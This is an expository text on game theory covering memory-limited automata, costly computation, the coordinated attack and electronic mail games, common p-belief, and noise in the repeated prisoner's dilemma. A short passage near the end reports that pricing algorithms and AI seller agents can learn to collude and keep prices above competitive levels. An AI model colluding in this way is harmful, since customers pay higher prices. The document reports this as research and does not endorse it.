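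In this model, the usual way of sustaining cooperation fails. Suppose both agents use the trigger strategy, which has a cooperating state and a punishing state. The threat of punishment works, so neither agent ever defects and neither uses the punishing state. A then drops that state to save the fee and becomes an automaton that always cooperates. B's best reply is now to always defect. Rubinstein compared the loss of the punishing state to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people don't use regularly.

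Threats can survive if the states that carry them out are also used in normal play. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) describes a pair of two-state automata that take turns cooperating. In the "Take" state, an automaton defects, and it switches to "Give" only after the other cooperates. In the "Give" state, it cooperates once and then returns to "Take". One automaton starts in each state, so the agents alternate between payoffs of 4 and 0 and average 2 each. If one agent refuses to give, the other stays in "Take" and keeps defecting. Both agents also need both states to take turns, so neither has an unused state.

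Full cooperation is possible if the agents first defect as a show of force. Each automaton defects until the other has also defected, then cooperates. If the other defects again, it returns to its opening state. Two such automata defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3. An agent that always defects against this automaton alternates between payoffs of 1 and 4, averaging 2.5. An agent that always cooperates gets 0, because the automaton keeps defecting.

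This arrangement lasts only if agents cannot change their automata during the game. The opening state is no longer needed after the first round, so an agent that could drop it would. Rubinstein's 1986 solution requires each automaton to remain optimal throughout play, which leaves only mutual defection and patterns of turn-taking. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analysed agents that choose their automata once, at the start, and showed that the show of force is an equilibrium for such agents.

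Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, replaced the tiny fee with a non-negligible cost, c, per state per round. With the payoffs above, the two-state automaton earns 3 − 2c and permanent defection earns 2.5 − c, so cooperation survives as long as c is at most 0.5. Their formula shows that a longer opening can't raise this limit. Above a cost of 2 per state, only mutual defection remains. If agents can replace their automata during the game, any positive cost rules out lasting mutual cooperation.

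Other versions of the model allow more cooperation. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) proved that if using memory reduces an agent's payoff and agents can choose their automata at random, every outcome the folk theorem allows becomes possible again. In the simulations of *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1996), populations that started out hostile learned to cooperate. A penalty on the size of an automaton destroyed this cooperation, but a penalty on each switch between states did no harm, since two agents that are cooperating steadily have little reason to switch.

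### When only counting has a price

In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) suggested that people cooperate in games of known length because keeping count of the rounds is a nuisance. They thought the business-card strategies were too complex to explain this cooperation.

In their model, an agent receives the other's last move as an input at the start of each round, so tit-for-tat needs no memory and costs nothing. Any strategy that does need memory costs at least α. Defecting in the last round against tit-for-tat gains 2 with their payoffs, but an agent has to track the round number to do it. If the game has N rounds and the discount factor is δ, that gain is worth 2δ^N at the outset. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium when

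α ≥ 2δ^N,

provided that N is more than 2 and δ is between 0.5 and 1. The second condition ensures that an agent can't profit by defecting earlier, or by defecting at random without keeping count.

With δ = 0.99, the required cost of memory falls quickly as the game gets longer:

| Rounds | Smallest cost that sustains tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.00009 |

Any cost, however small, can sustain cooperation if the game is long enough. This can happen even if only one agent faces the cost. That agent plays tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

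Penalizing memory therefore supports cooperation in Halpern and Pass's model but undermines it in Rubinstein's, because the two models penalize retaliation differently. Rubinstein's tit-for-tat has two states and unconditional cooperation has one, so an agent that expects no defection can reduce its penalty by giving up the ability to retaliate. Halpern and Pass penalize only memory beyond what is needed to react to the last move. If their tit-for-tat carried even a slightly larger penalty than always cooperating, the best reply to it in a long game would be to always cooperate, and mutual tit-for-tat would no longer be an equilibrium, as in Rubinstein's model. Their result thus depends on the assumption that retaliating is easier than counting rounds. That seems reasonable for people in a long game, but it is harder to defend for software, which needs very little memory to store a round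 number.

Neither model lowers an agent's payoff for the effort of working out which strategy is best. Rubinstein explicitly excluded this effort, and Halpern and Pass assumed that the agents already had enough experience to know the best strategy.

Deducting points for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium, so that whatever strategies the players choose, at least one of them would gain by switching. In Halpern and Pass's example, A and B play rock-paper-scissors, and each has 1 deducted from their payoff for playing a fixed action or 2 for choosing at random. If A chooses at random, some fixed action would earn at least as much on average against B's strategy, with 1 less deducted, so A gains by switching to it. The same is true for B. If both play fixed actions, at least one of them gains by switching to the action that beats the other's.

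Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only when randomising carries no penalty. Halpern and Pass prove that this condition also guarantees one in their model, for a finite set of basic programs. The lack of an exact equilibrium may also matter little. If the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty, an agent can toss coins to get extremely close to probabilities of one third. The game still has no exact equilibrium, but it has an approximate one in which neither agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

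### Unequal computing power

In the cases discussed so far, a limited agent loses at most a little when it plays against an unlimited one. In games of pure conflict it could lose more, because the unlimited agent might learn to predict its moves.

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The stronger agent wins 1 from the weaker if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the weaker agent tosses its coin fairly, it averages 0 whatever the other does. In the infinitely repeated game considered here, each agent plays through an automaton, with n states for the weaker agent and m for the stronger. Each agent may choose its automaton at random before play begins, but the automaton must follow fixed rules.

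Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the advantage does not help in the long run if m grows more slowly than exponentially with n. In Neyman's version of the proof, the weaker agent tosses a coin n times before the game and builds an automaton that repeats the resulting sequence. Suppose n is 1,000 and the stronger agent has a million states. From any given state, the chance that the stronger agent averages more than 0.2 over one run of the sequence is at most about two in a billion. Its automaton can begin a run in only a million different states, so the chance that even one of them does that well is at most about 0.2%, and the stronger agent will almost certainly do little better than chance despite having a thousand times as many states.

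Conversely, an exponential advantage is decisive. In Ben-Porath's method, the stronger agent lists every automaton with n states, assumes it faces the first one, and plays the perfect reply. When it loses a round, it rules that automaton out and moves on to the next. Eventually it reaches the right one and wins every round from then on, so the weaker agent's average payoff falls from 0 to −1.

This takes n^(2n+2)·2^n states, or about 10^25 when n is 10. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, reduced the number to 2^n times a power of n, which is less than a billion when n is 10. The saving is possible because the stronger agent needs to know only what the weaker automaton does while it is losing. Makarov also proved that the number of states can't be much smaller than 2^n.

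An agent with 1,000 states has about 10 bits of memory, and its rival needs somewhat more than 1,000 bits to predict it, which is still very little. But an agent with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 states, and no computer has the 10^30 bits needed to defeat it in this way. This protection depends on the model letting an automaton store its random sequence in its transition rules, which don't count as memory. A real program with 100 bits of memory would have to generate the sequence from a short key. Like the secret punishments that rely on encryption, it would be safe only while its rival couldn't work out the key.

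Unequal memory affects cooperation mainly by changing each agent's floor, the payoff it can secure whatever the other does. Ben-Porath's theorem implies that two agents whose memories differ by less than an exponential factor have almost the same floors as unlimited agents, so the folk theorem still describes what they can achieve together. A larger gap can lower the weaker agent's floor and make it accept a worse deal, depending on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor stays at 1, because always defecting takes a single state and works even if the other agent predicts it. But a guard who has to choose which of two gates to watch does much worse against an intruder who can predict the choice.

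If extra computing power keeps giving agents an advantage, they may never settle on how much to use. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018) describes a game in which two agents compete to solve more cryptographic puzzles. Assuming the puzzles are hard, any program that runs in polynomial time loses to a slower one that solves more of them, so the game has no equilibrium among such programs. The paper compares the game to the race for better hardware among Bitcoin miners.

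Memory limits can help cooperation by keeping an agent from finding the right moment to defect, sometimes even if only one of the two agents has such a limit. They can harm cooperation by discouraging an agent from keeping a punishment ready, and they can make an agent predictable enough for others to exploit. An agent uses the same memory to count, retaliate and act unpredictably, so simply reducing its memory could either help or harm cooperation.

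## Unreliable messages and the lack of common knowledge

Two agents that have found a good joint plan, and have enough memory to carry it out, must still make sure that both will follow it. If they are far apart, they must do this by exchanging messages, some of which may never arrive. They can ask for confirmation, but sometimes no number of confirmations is enough, and sometimes each extra one does harm.

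### The coordinated attack problem

Generals A and B are camped on opposite hills, with their enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too.

Suppose A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A can't tell that it arrived, so A won't attack without a reply. B understands this and sends a confirmation, which also arrives. But B can't tell that the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore needs A to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

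*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no finite exchange of messages is enough. Suppose some set of rules sometimes leads to an attack and guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone. Take a case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have been delivered, because the generals have no plan to attack unless a message gets through. Whoever sent the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it hadn't. The other general would then attack too, because the rules guarantee that neither attacks alone. The generals would therefore attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest.

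So if the rules guarantee that neither general attacks alone, neither ever attacks, even when every messenger gets through. Engineers met this problem in the 1970s while designing computer networks and databases. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

### Why the generals need common knowledge

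Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to the endless levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" that make up common knowledge. They introduce the idea with a puzzle about two muddy children, Alice and Bob, who can each see the mud on the other's forehead but not on their own. Both therefore know that at least one forehead is muddy. However many times their father asks whether they can prove that they are muddy themselves, both answer no.

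Now suppose the father begins by announcing that at least one of them is muddy. Both answer no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but until the announcement Alice didn't know that Bob knew it.

Alice and Bob need only two levels of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every level, because a general who attacks can then infer that the other is attacking too, that the other has inferred the same, and so on. Each delivered message adds only one level. After the first message, General B knows General A's plan. After the confirmation, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can go missing, sending them cannot create common knowledge that would not have arisen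 without them.

Uncertain delays cause the same problem even if every message arrives. Suppose a message from A to B takes either no time or exactly one second, and has no timestamp. A has to wait one second after sending it to be sure that B has it. For all B knows, the message arrived instantly, so B has to wait one second after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so A and B never reach common knowledge that B has the message. If they share a clock and A writes the sending time on the message, they have common knowledge one second after A sends it.

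Strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge among real computers or people, since they never register anything at exactly the same instant. They still coordinate all the time because, as Halpern and Moses explain, few tasks require perfect simultaneity. The sites of a distributed database, for example, can record a transaction at slightly different moments, as long as they all do so within a short interval. But looser timing doesn't solve the problem of lost messages. No rules can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow, so the generals have to do without a guarantee.

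### Accepting a small risk

Suppose A decides to attack and sends three messengers, and B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If each messenger independently has a 10% chance of failing, A will attack alone only 0.1% of the time.

This depends on the failures being independent. If the enemy closes the valley, all three messengers fail together. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which messages get through. Their solution uses a random number that the adversary can't see. When both generals favour an attack, it works as follows:

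1. A draws a number k between 1 and R, with equal probabilities. The generals then exchange messages for R rounds, and A includes k in every message.
2. Each general keeps a level, which starts at 0. On learning that the other has reached level n, a general moves up to level n + 1, unless already there or higher.
3. After the last round, a general attacks if he knows k and his level is at least k.

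Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that these levels correspond exactly to levels of knowledge about what both generals favour. The generals' levels never differ by more than one. Suppose R is 100 and the adversary delivers every message in the first 49 rounds, only A's message in round 50, and nothing after that. B finishes at level 50 and A at level 49. Both attack if k is 49 or less, and neither does if k is 51 or more. B attacks alone only if k is exactly 50, which has a probability of 1%.

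Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also proved that no method can reduce the chance that the generals disagree below 1/R in the worst case. The probability of an attack must be 0 if no messages arrive and 1 if all of them arrive. A chain of R steps connects these two cases, and each step can change the probability by no more than the chance of disagreement, so that chance must be at least 1/R. Halving the risk takes twice as many rounds against an adversary, while each extra messenger cuts it tenfold when failures are independent.

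### The electronic mail game

Computers can simply follow such rules, but a general who cares about the outcome will ask whether attacking is worth the risk. In 1989 Rubinstein published a game in which the generals don't insist on certainty and attack whenever it gives them a higher expected payoff. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a version in which the enemy is strong or weak with equal probability, and only A learns which. The payoffs against a weak enemy are:

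| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| A waits | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game in which attacking is worthwhile if the other general is at least two-thirds likely to attack. Against a strong enemy, attacking always gives −2 and waiting gives 0.

If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability e. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack. If e is 0.01, the computers send a total of 100 messages on average.

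Consider a general whose computer has sent a message and received no reply. Either the message went missing, with probability e, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − e)e. The probability that the general's own message went missing is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e),

which is always more than one half. For e = 0.01 it is 50.25%.

The generals' decisions then follow in order:

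1. If A knows that the enemy is strong, A waits.
2. If B has received nothing, the enemy is strong with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 99%, so B waits.
3. If A's computer has sent one message and received no reply, there is a 50.25% chance that B received nothing and will wait. The chance that B will attack is at most 49.75%, well short of two-thirds, so A waits.
4. If B's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply, there is a 50.25% chance that the confirmation went missing. In that case A is in the position described in step 3 and will wait, so B waits too.

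The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange. At each stage, attacking has an expected payoff of at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51. The generals therefore never attack, even after a hundred confirmations, when both are certain that the enemy is weak.

Making the channel more reliable doesn't help, because 1/(2 − e) stays above one half for any e above 0. If e were exactly 0, the enemy's weakness would be common knowledge and a joint attack would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this difference as a sharp discontinuity.

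The result depends on how risky it is to attack alone. If a general lost 0.5 instead of 2 by attacking alone, they would need only one-third confidence that the other would attack. A could then attack on learning that the enemy was weak, and B could attack on receiving the first message. A's confidence of 49.75% would be enough. The endless confirmations prevent cooperation only when cooperating requires more than about 50% confidence, as in the stag hunt, where the threshold is 75%.

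### Agents that reason only a few steps

Rubinstein didn't believe that real people would behave this way, and suspected that mathematical induction explained the difference. Strzalecki made this precise by modeling agents that reason for a limited number of steps and assume that others reason for fewer. In this model, the same finite number of messages is enough for all agents to coordinate, however many steps they can reason.

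Suppose, for example, that the simplest agents always attack, and that agents one step above them attack whenever they know the enemy is weak. Suppose every more sophisticated agent thinks the other general is at least two-thirds likely to be one of these two types. Such an agent will attack once it knows that the other general knows the enemy is weak. One message and one confirmation are then enough for both generals to attack, whatever their types.

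The result depends on what agents believe about each other's limits. If each agent is instead certain that the other reasons exactly one step less, the number of messages required keeps growing with the number of steps they reason. If the simplest agents never attack, nobody else does either. Limited reasoning therefore makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it. The result still holds if some agents have unlimited reasoning, as long as there aren't too many of them.

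Experimental evidence suggests that this advantage may not last. Strzalecki cites an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people at first coordinated after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they required more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports another experiment, in which participants tried to coordinate as soon as they had some shared knowledge. According to the paper, they did so because moderately deep shared knowledge seemed to them the same as common knowledge.

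### When the confirmations stop

Unlimited reasoners can also coordinate if the exchange has a known end. Suppose A's computer sends one message only if the enemy is weak, and B's computer can't reply. A attacks if the enemy is weak, and B attacks if the message arrives. If the chance of losing the message is e = 0.01, A is 99% confident that B will attack when the enemy is weak, and B is certain that A will attack once the message arrives, so this is an equilibrium.

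Now allow one confirmation. If A doesn't receive it, A's confidence that B got the first message falls to 49.75%, and A waits. So A attacks only after receiving the confirmation. B attacks after receiving the first message, being 99% confident that the confirmation will arrive. In general, the generals can attack together only if every permitted message arrives, which has a probability of (1 − e)^n for n messages:

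| Messages permitted | Chance of a joint attack on a weak enemy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 0% |

The extra confirmations do harm because, when a reply is possible, not receiving one gives the sender reason to doubt that the message arrived. In an exchange with no set limit, the last message sent always goes unanswered, so one of the generals is always left with this doubt. If both know that no reply is coming, silence doesn't reduce the sender's confidence.

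In the original game, the generals can't stop this process. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) makes messages voluntary and costly, and finds several equilibria. In one, the agents ignore messages. In another, the informed agent sends a single message and both act on it if it arrives. A test of evolutionary stability, which asks whether a population would keep using a strategy when a few members try others, eliminates the equilibrium in which agents ignore messages but not those with longer exchanges, so agents could still settle on more confirmations than they need.

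Another solution is a mediator, a third party who sees that the enemy is weak and sends each general a separate message. A general who receives one can be 99% confident that the other did too, and both attack with a probability of about 98%, although neither knows for certain that the other knows the enemy is weak. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* proposes this solution and concludes that the design of the communication protocol matters more than how many levels of knowledge it produces. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, add that agents may be able to coordinate if their messages tend to arrive or fail together. An agent that receives its own message then has better reason to think that the others received theirs.

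Removing the automatic replies solves only part of the problem. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that coordination can still fail with more realistic timing, and with more than two agents who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also fail when agents choose whether to communicate. The proof of the two generals' problem covers every possible protocol, so it doesn't depend on automatic replies. Real channels can therefore support coordination with a high probability but can't guarantee it, and a poorly chosen protocol can reduce that probability to zero.

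### Common p-belief

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet identified a kind of near-certainty that can replace common knowledge, called common p-belief. An agent p-believes a fact if it assigns the fact a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if both agents p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, both agents p-believe that it has happened. If both agents also p-believe some fact whenever that event happens, the event makes the fact common p-belief, so the agents don't have to check each level separately.

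In the game with one message, the message's arrival is such an event. B is certain that it arrived, and A is 99% confident. Since both also know that the enemy is weak, the enemy's weakness is common 0.99-belief. In the endless exchange, if exactly ten messages arrive, the sender of the tenth gets no reply and is only 49.75% confident that it arrived. The arrival of at least ten messages is therefore not such an event for any p above one half. The same is true of any other number of messages, so the enemy's weakness never becomes common p-belief for any such p.

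*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) presents Monderer and Samet's result for strict equilibria, in which any agent that changed its action alone would do worse. If the payoffs are common p-belief with high enough probability, and p is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the agents very probably play the same actions as in the strict equilibrium. In the generals' game, a p of two-thirds is enough.

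*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that chains of belief that sound similar can be much weaker, using an example that works like a die roll. A learns which of four groups the roll falls in: {1, 2}, {3}, {4} or {5, 6}. B learns only whether the roll is in {1, 3, 4}. The fact in question is that the roll is at most 3, and an agent believes something if it is at least 60% confident of it.

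Suppose the roll is 3. B is two-thirds confident that A believes the fact, which A does for rolls of 1 and 3. B is also two-thirds confident that A believes that B believes it, which A does for rolls of 3 and 4. B therefore believes each claim, but is only one-third confident that both are true, since that requires a 3. Every link in the chain "A believes that B believes that A believes" holds, yet the fact isn't common 0.6-belief. Agents that check each link separately can therefore be far too optimistic about whether they will coordinate.

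Common p-belief can also be used to calculate how reliable a broadcast has to be. Suppose the generals' plan needs every member of a larger group to attack, and a mediator sends each member one message with an independent 1% chance of failure. A member that receives its message needs to be at least two-thirds confident that all the others received theirs. With 41 members, that confidence is just under 67%, which is barely enough, and with 42 it is too low. If the mediator sends every message twice and failures are still independent, the limit rises to more than 4,000 members, even if no one confirms receipt.

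## Mistaken and misread actions in repeated dealings

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can judge one another by their actions and rely less on messages that may get lost. But actions can mislead too. A delivery may fall short because the supplier cheated or because a lorry broke down, and a buyer may miscount a full delivery. The breakdown causes an execution error, in which an agent does something it didn't intend, while the miscount is a misperception. Even rare errors of either kind can ruin strategies that work perfectly without them.

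### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | cooperates | **defects** | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
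| B | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

B retaliates in round 4, while A copies B's cooperation from round 3. A then retaliates in round 5, and the two continue to take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Each agent now averages 2.5 per round. If an agent cooperates when it meant to defect, both go back to cooperating, but if it defects when it meant to cooperate, both defect until the next error.

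The long-run result is worse than 2.5. Suppose each action independently goes wrong with probability e. A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copies A's move in round 8, and so on back to the start. Each error in this chain reverses all the moves that come after it. The probability that a move in round t is cooperative is therefore

½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t,

which approaches one half for any small e above 0. The moves that A and B make in the same round belong to separate chains with independent errors, so all four outcomes become equally frequent. Each agent's average payoff falls from 3 to

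(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Making errors rarer only delays this. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of cooperation falls to 57% after 100 rounds. With 0.1%, the same drop takes 1,000 rounds. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, described this as a drastic deterioration at arbitrarily low noise levels. Two agents can ignore an error rate of 0.1% if they expect to meet only 20 times, but not if they expect a long partnership.

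If errors can only turn cooperation into defection, as with the lorry, tit-for-tat does even worse. No accident can then end a run of mutual defection, so both agents eventually get 1 in every round.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat also cooperates after the other agent cooperates, but after a defection it cooperates with probability g. If g is one third, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. With a 1% error rate, two such agents each receive an average payoff of about 2.97 per round.

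The limit on g comes from the partner's temptation to exploit it. There are two main ways to do so:

- A can defect once and then cooperate. This gains 2 immediately. B retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, which costs A 3. A doesn't profit as long as 2 is at most 3(1 − g), so g can be at most one third.
- A can always defect. It then gets 5 whenever B forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than cooperating as long as g is at most one half.

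The smaller limit applies. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The formula that Molander and later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

which gives one third here. It assumes rare errors and very patient agents. At a discount factor of 0.9, A cares less about B's retaliation, and the limit falls to about 26%.

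The next table shows the effects of different amounts of forgiveness. The last two columns give the average payoff, ignoring errors, of a partner that tries to exploit the forgiving agent.

| Chance of forgiving | Two forgiving agents, 1% errors | Partner alternates defecting and cooperating | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| One third | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
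| One half | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 2.99 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first 10%. Increasing it beyond one third adds almost nothing to what two honest agents earn, and it makes exploitation profitable.

Molander concluded that an agent can be generous without risking exploitation, which is true in the sense that a self-interested partner gains nothing by exploiting it. But a partner that defects anyway still harms the generous agent. Against a permanent defector, an agent that forgives a third of the time averages a payoff of 0.67 per round, while plain tit-for-tat averages almost 1.

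Generosity also does badly where defection is common. In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of agents with random strategies, in which the more successful strategies spread. Strategies close to permanent defection usually took over first. A strategy close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat could spread only after that.

### Contrition and other repairs

Agents can also recover from errors without forgiving at random. In contrite tit-for-tat, an agent that has defected without provocation accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A defects by accident, B defects once in response while A goes back to cooperating, and then both cooperate again. This requires A to know that it was at fault.

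An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. Suppose two such agents, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by accident. A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

Tit-for-two-tats is simpler. An agent defects only after the other has defected twice in a row, so it ignores a single accident.

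| Rule | Total cost to the pair of one accidental defection | Average payoff of a permanent defector against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round until the next error | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 3 on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-two-tats does best in this table, but an agent can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, which never triggers retaliation. The exploiter averages 4 and its victim 1.5. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a permanent defector every second round and averages only 0.5. The defector averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, so even slight impatience makes defection the better choice.

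Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoners-Dilemma*, compared win-stay, lose-shift with generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat in tournaments and in simulations where successful strategies spread. The generous version was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to noise, and the contrite version did even better against those that had. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

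The difference between the first two makes sense, because a contrite agent ends the feuds that it started by accident, while a generous agent can end a feud whoever started it. If a plain tit-for-tat player makes the mistake, a contrite partner retaliates, the tit-for-tat player answers the retaliation, and the feud goes on. Contrition therefore works best when both agents are contrite.

In far larger tournaments since then, no rule has been best everywhere. For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew competitors at random from a pool of 195 strategies. In 1,150 tournaments where up to 10% of actions went wrong, the most successful strategy was DBS, with a median rank of first. DBS builds a model of how the other agent behaves and treats a departure from the model as an accident unless the departure persists. Generosity helped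 in noisy tournaments, and quick retaliation helped in short matches.

### When agents disagree about what happened

So far, both agents have seen every action correctly, even those taken by mistake. Game theorists call this public monitoring, meaning that everyone sees the same signal of what happened, though the signal may be misleading. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own signal and doesn't know what the others saw.

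Contrite tit-for-tat does not recover from private errors. Suppose both agents cooperate, but B thinks it saw A defect. B defects in the next round and considers this justified. A knows that it cooperated, so it treats B's defection as unprovoked and defects in the following round. By then B has gone back to cooperating, and sees a second offence. The two keep alternating defections, as a pair of tit-for-tat players would, and each believes that the other started it. Agents using win-stay, lose-shift recover from the same misperception after one round of mutual defection, because they don't need to agree on who was to blame.

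Private errors also weaken the reason to punish. Suppose both agents play the trigger strategy with a discount factor of 0.9, and each occasionally misreads a move. In the first round, B thinks it sees A defect. But B knows that A's strategy is to cooperate, so B must have misread the move. A has probably noticed nothing wrong and will cooperate again. B would get 5 once and about 1 per round afterward if it punished A, but can expect about 3 per round if it ignores the apparent defection, so it prefers to ignore it. But if B always ignores such signals, A can defect without being punished.

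This problem doesn't arise when the signal is public. Both agents see it and expect the punishment to begin, so each does best by defecting too. Agents with private information can create a shared record by telling each other what they saw, provided the messages arrive and are honest.

### Price wars that nobody caused

A public signal has its own drawback, because agents sometimes have to punish each other even though they know that nobody cheated. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem for a cartel in which each firm has promised to restrict its output to keep the price high. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

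Suppose two firms play the prisoner's dilemma each month with a discount factor of 0.9. The price has a 10% chance of collapsing if both keep their promise and a 60% chance if one cheats. Cheating gains a firm 2 this month but makes a price war next month 50 percentage points more likely. To deter cheating, a war must cost each firm at least 2/(0.9 × 0.5), or 4.44. A three-month war costs slightly too little, at 4.36, so the war must last at least four months, which costs 5.25.

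In equilibrium, neither firm ever cheats, and both know that every collapse comes from weak demand. They still have to fight, because if they excused one collapse on these grounds, they would have to excuse them all, and cheating would then be profitable. The agreement lasts ten months on average before each four-month war, so over time each firm averages 34/14, or about 2.43, instead of 3.

False alarms cause this loss, while missed detections do much less harm. In the model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers may fail to notice that a rival has undercut them, but they never see a bad signal when everyone has kept to the agreed price. They can therefore threaten permanent punishment without ever having to carry it out. Missed detections only require the sellers to be more patient. With the payoffs above, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough if they detect every deviation,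 0.67 if they detect half, and 0.91 if they detect a tenth.

Software can learn to collude in this way by trial and error. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms came to set prices above the competitive level and sustained them with rewards and punishments, including when they monitored each other imperfectly. Customers would be better off if this cooperation failed.

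### How people play when actions go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports the main experiment with people. In it, 384 volunteers at Harvard played the prisoner's dilemma through computers with a series of anonymous partners. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, which gives an average of eight rounds. In the main condition, the computer reversed each move with a probability of 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the partner received between 1.5 and 4 times as many.

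At the lowest ratio, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher ratios, cooperation could also be an equilibrium, and they cooperated in 49% to 61%. For the highest ratio, the researchers also tried lower error rates:

| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after punishing a partner |
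|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People tolerated a defection much more when it might have been an accident, and many gave this as their reason. An error rate of 1/8 reduced cooperation, but a rate of 1/16 did not.

Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies people were using. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-two-tats was common at the two highest ratios, as were versions of the trigger strategy that wait for two or three bad rounds before giving up on a partner. At the highest ratio, tit-for-two-tats earned an expected 29.7 points per partner and permanent defection 21.0. Plain tit-for-tat earned nearly as much as tit-for-two-tats, 29.0, because most of its partners were forgiving enough to end the feuds it usually gets stuck in.

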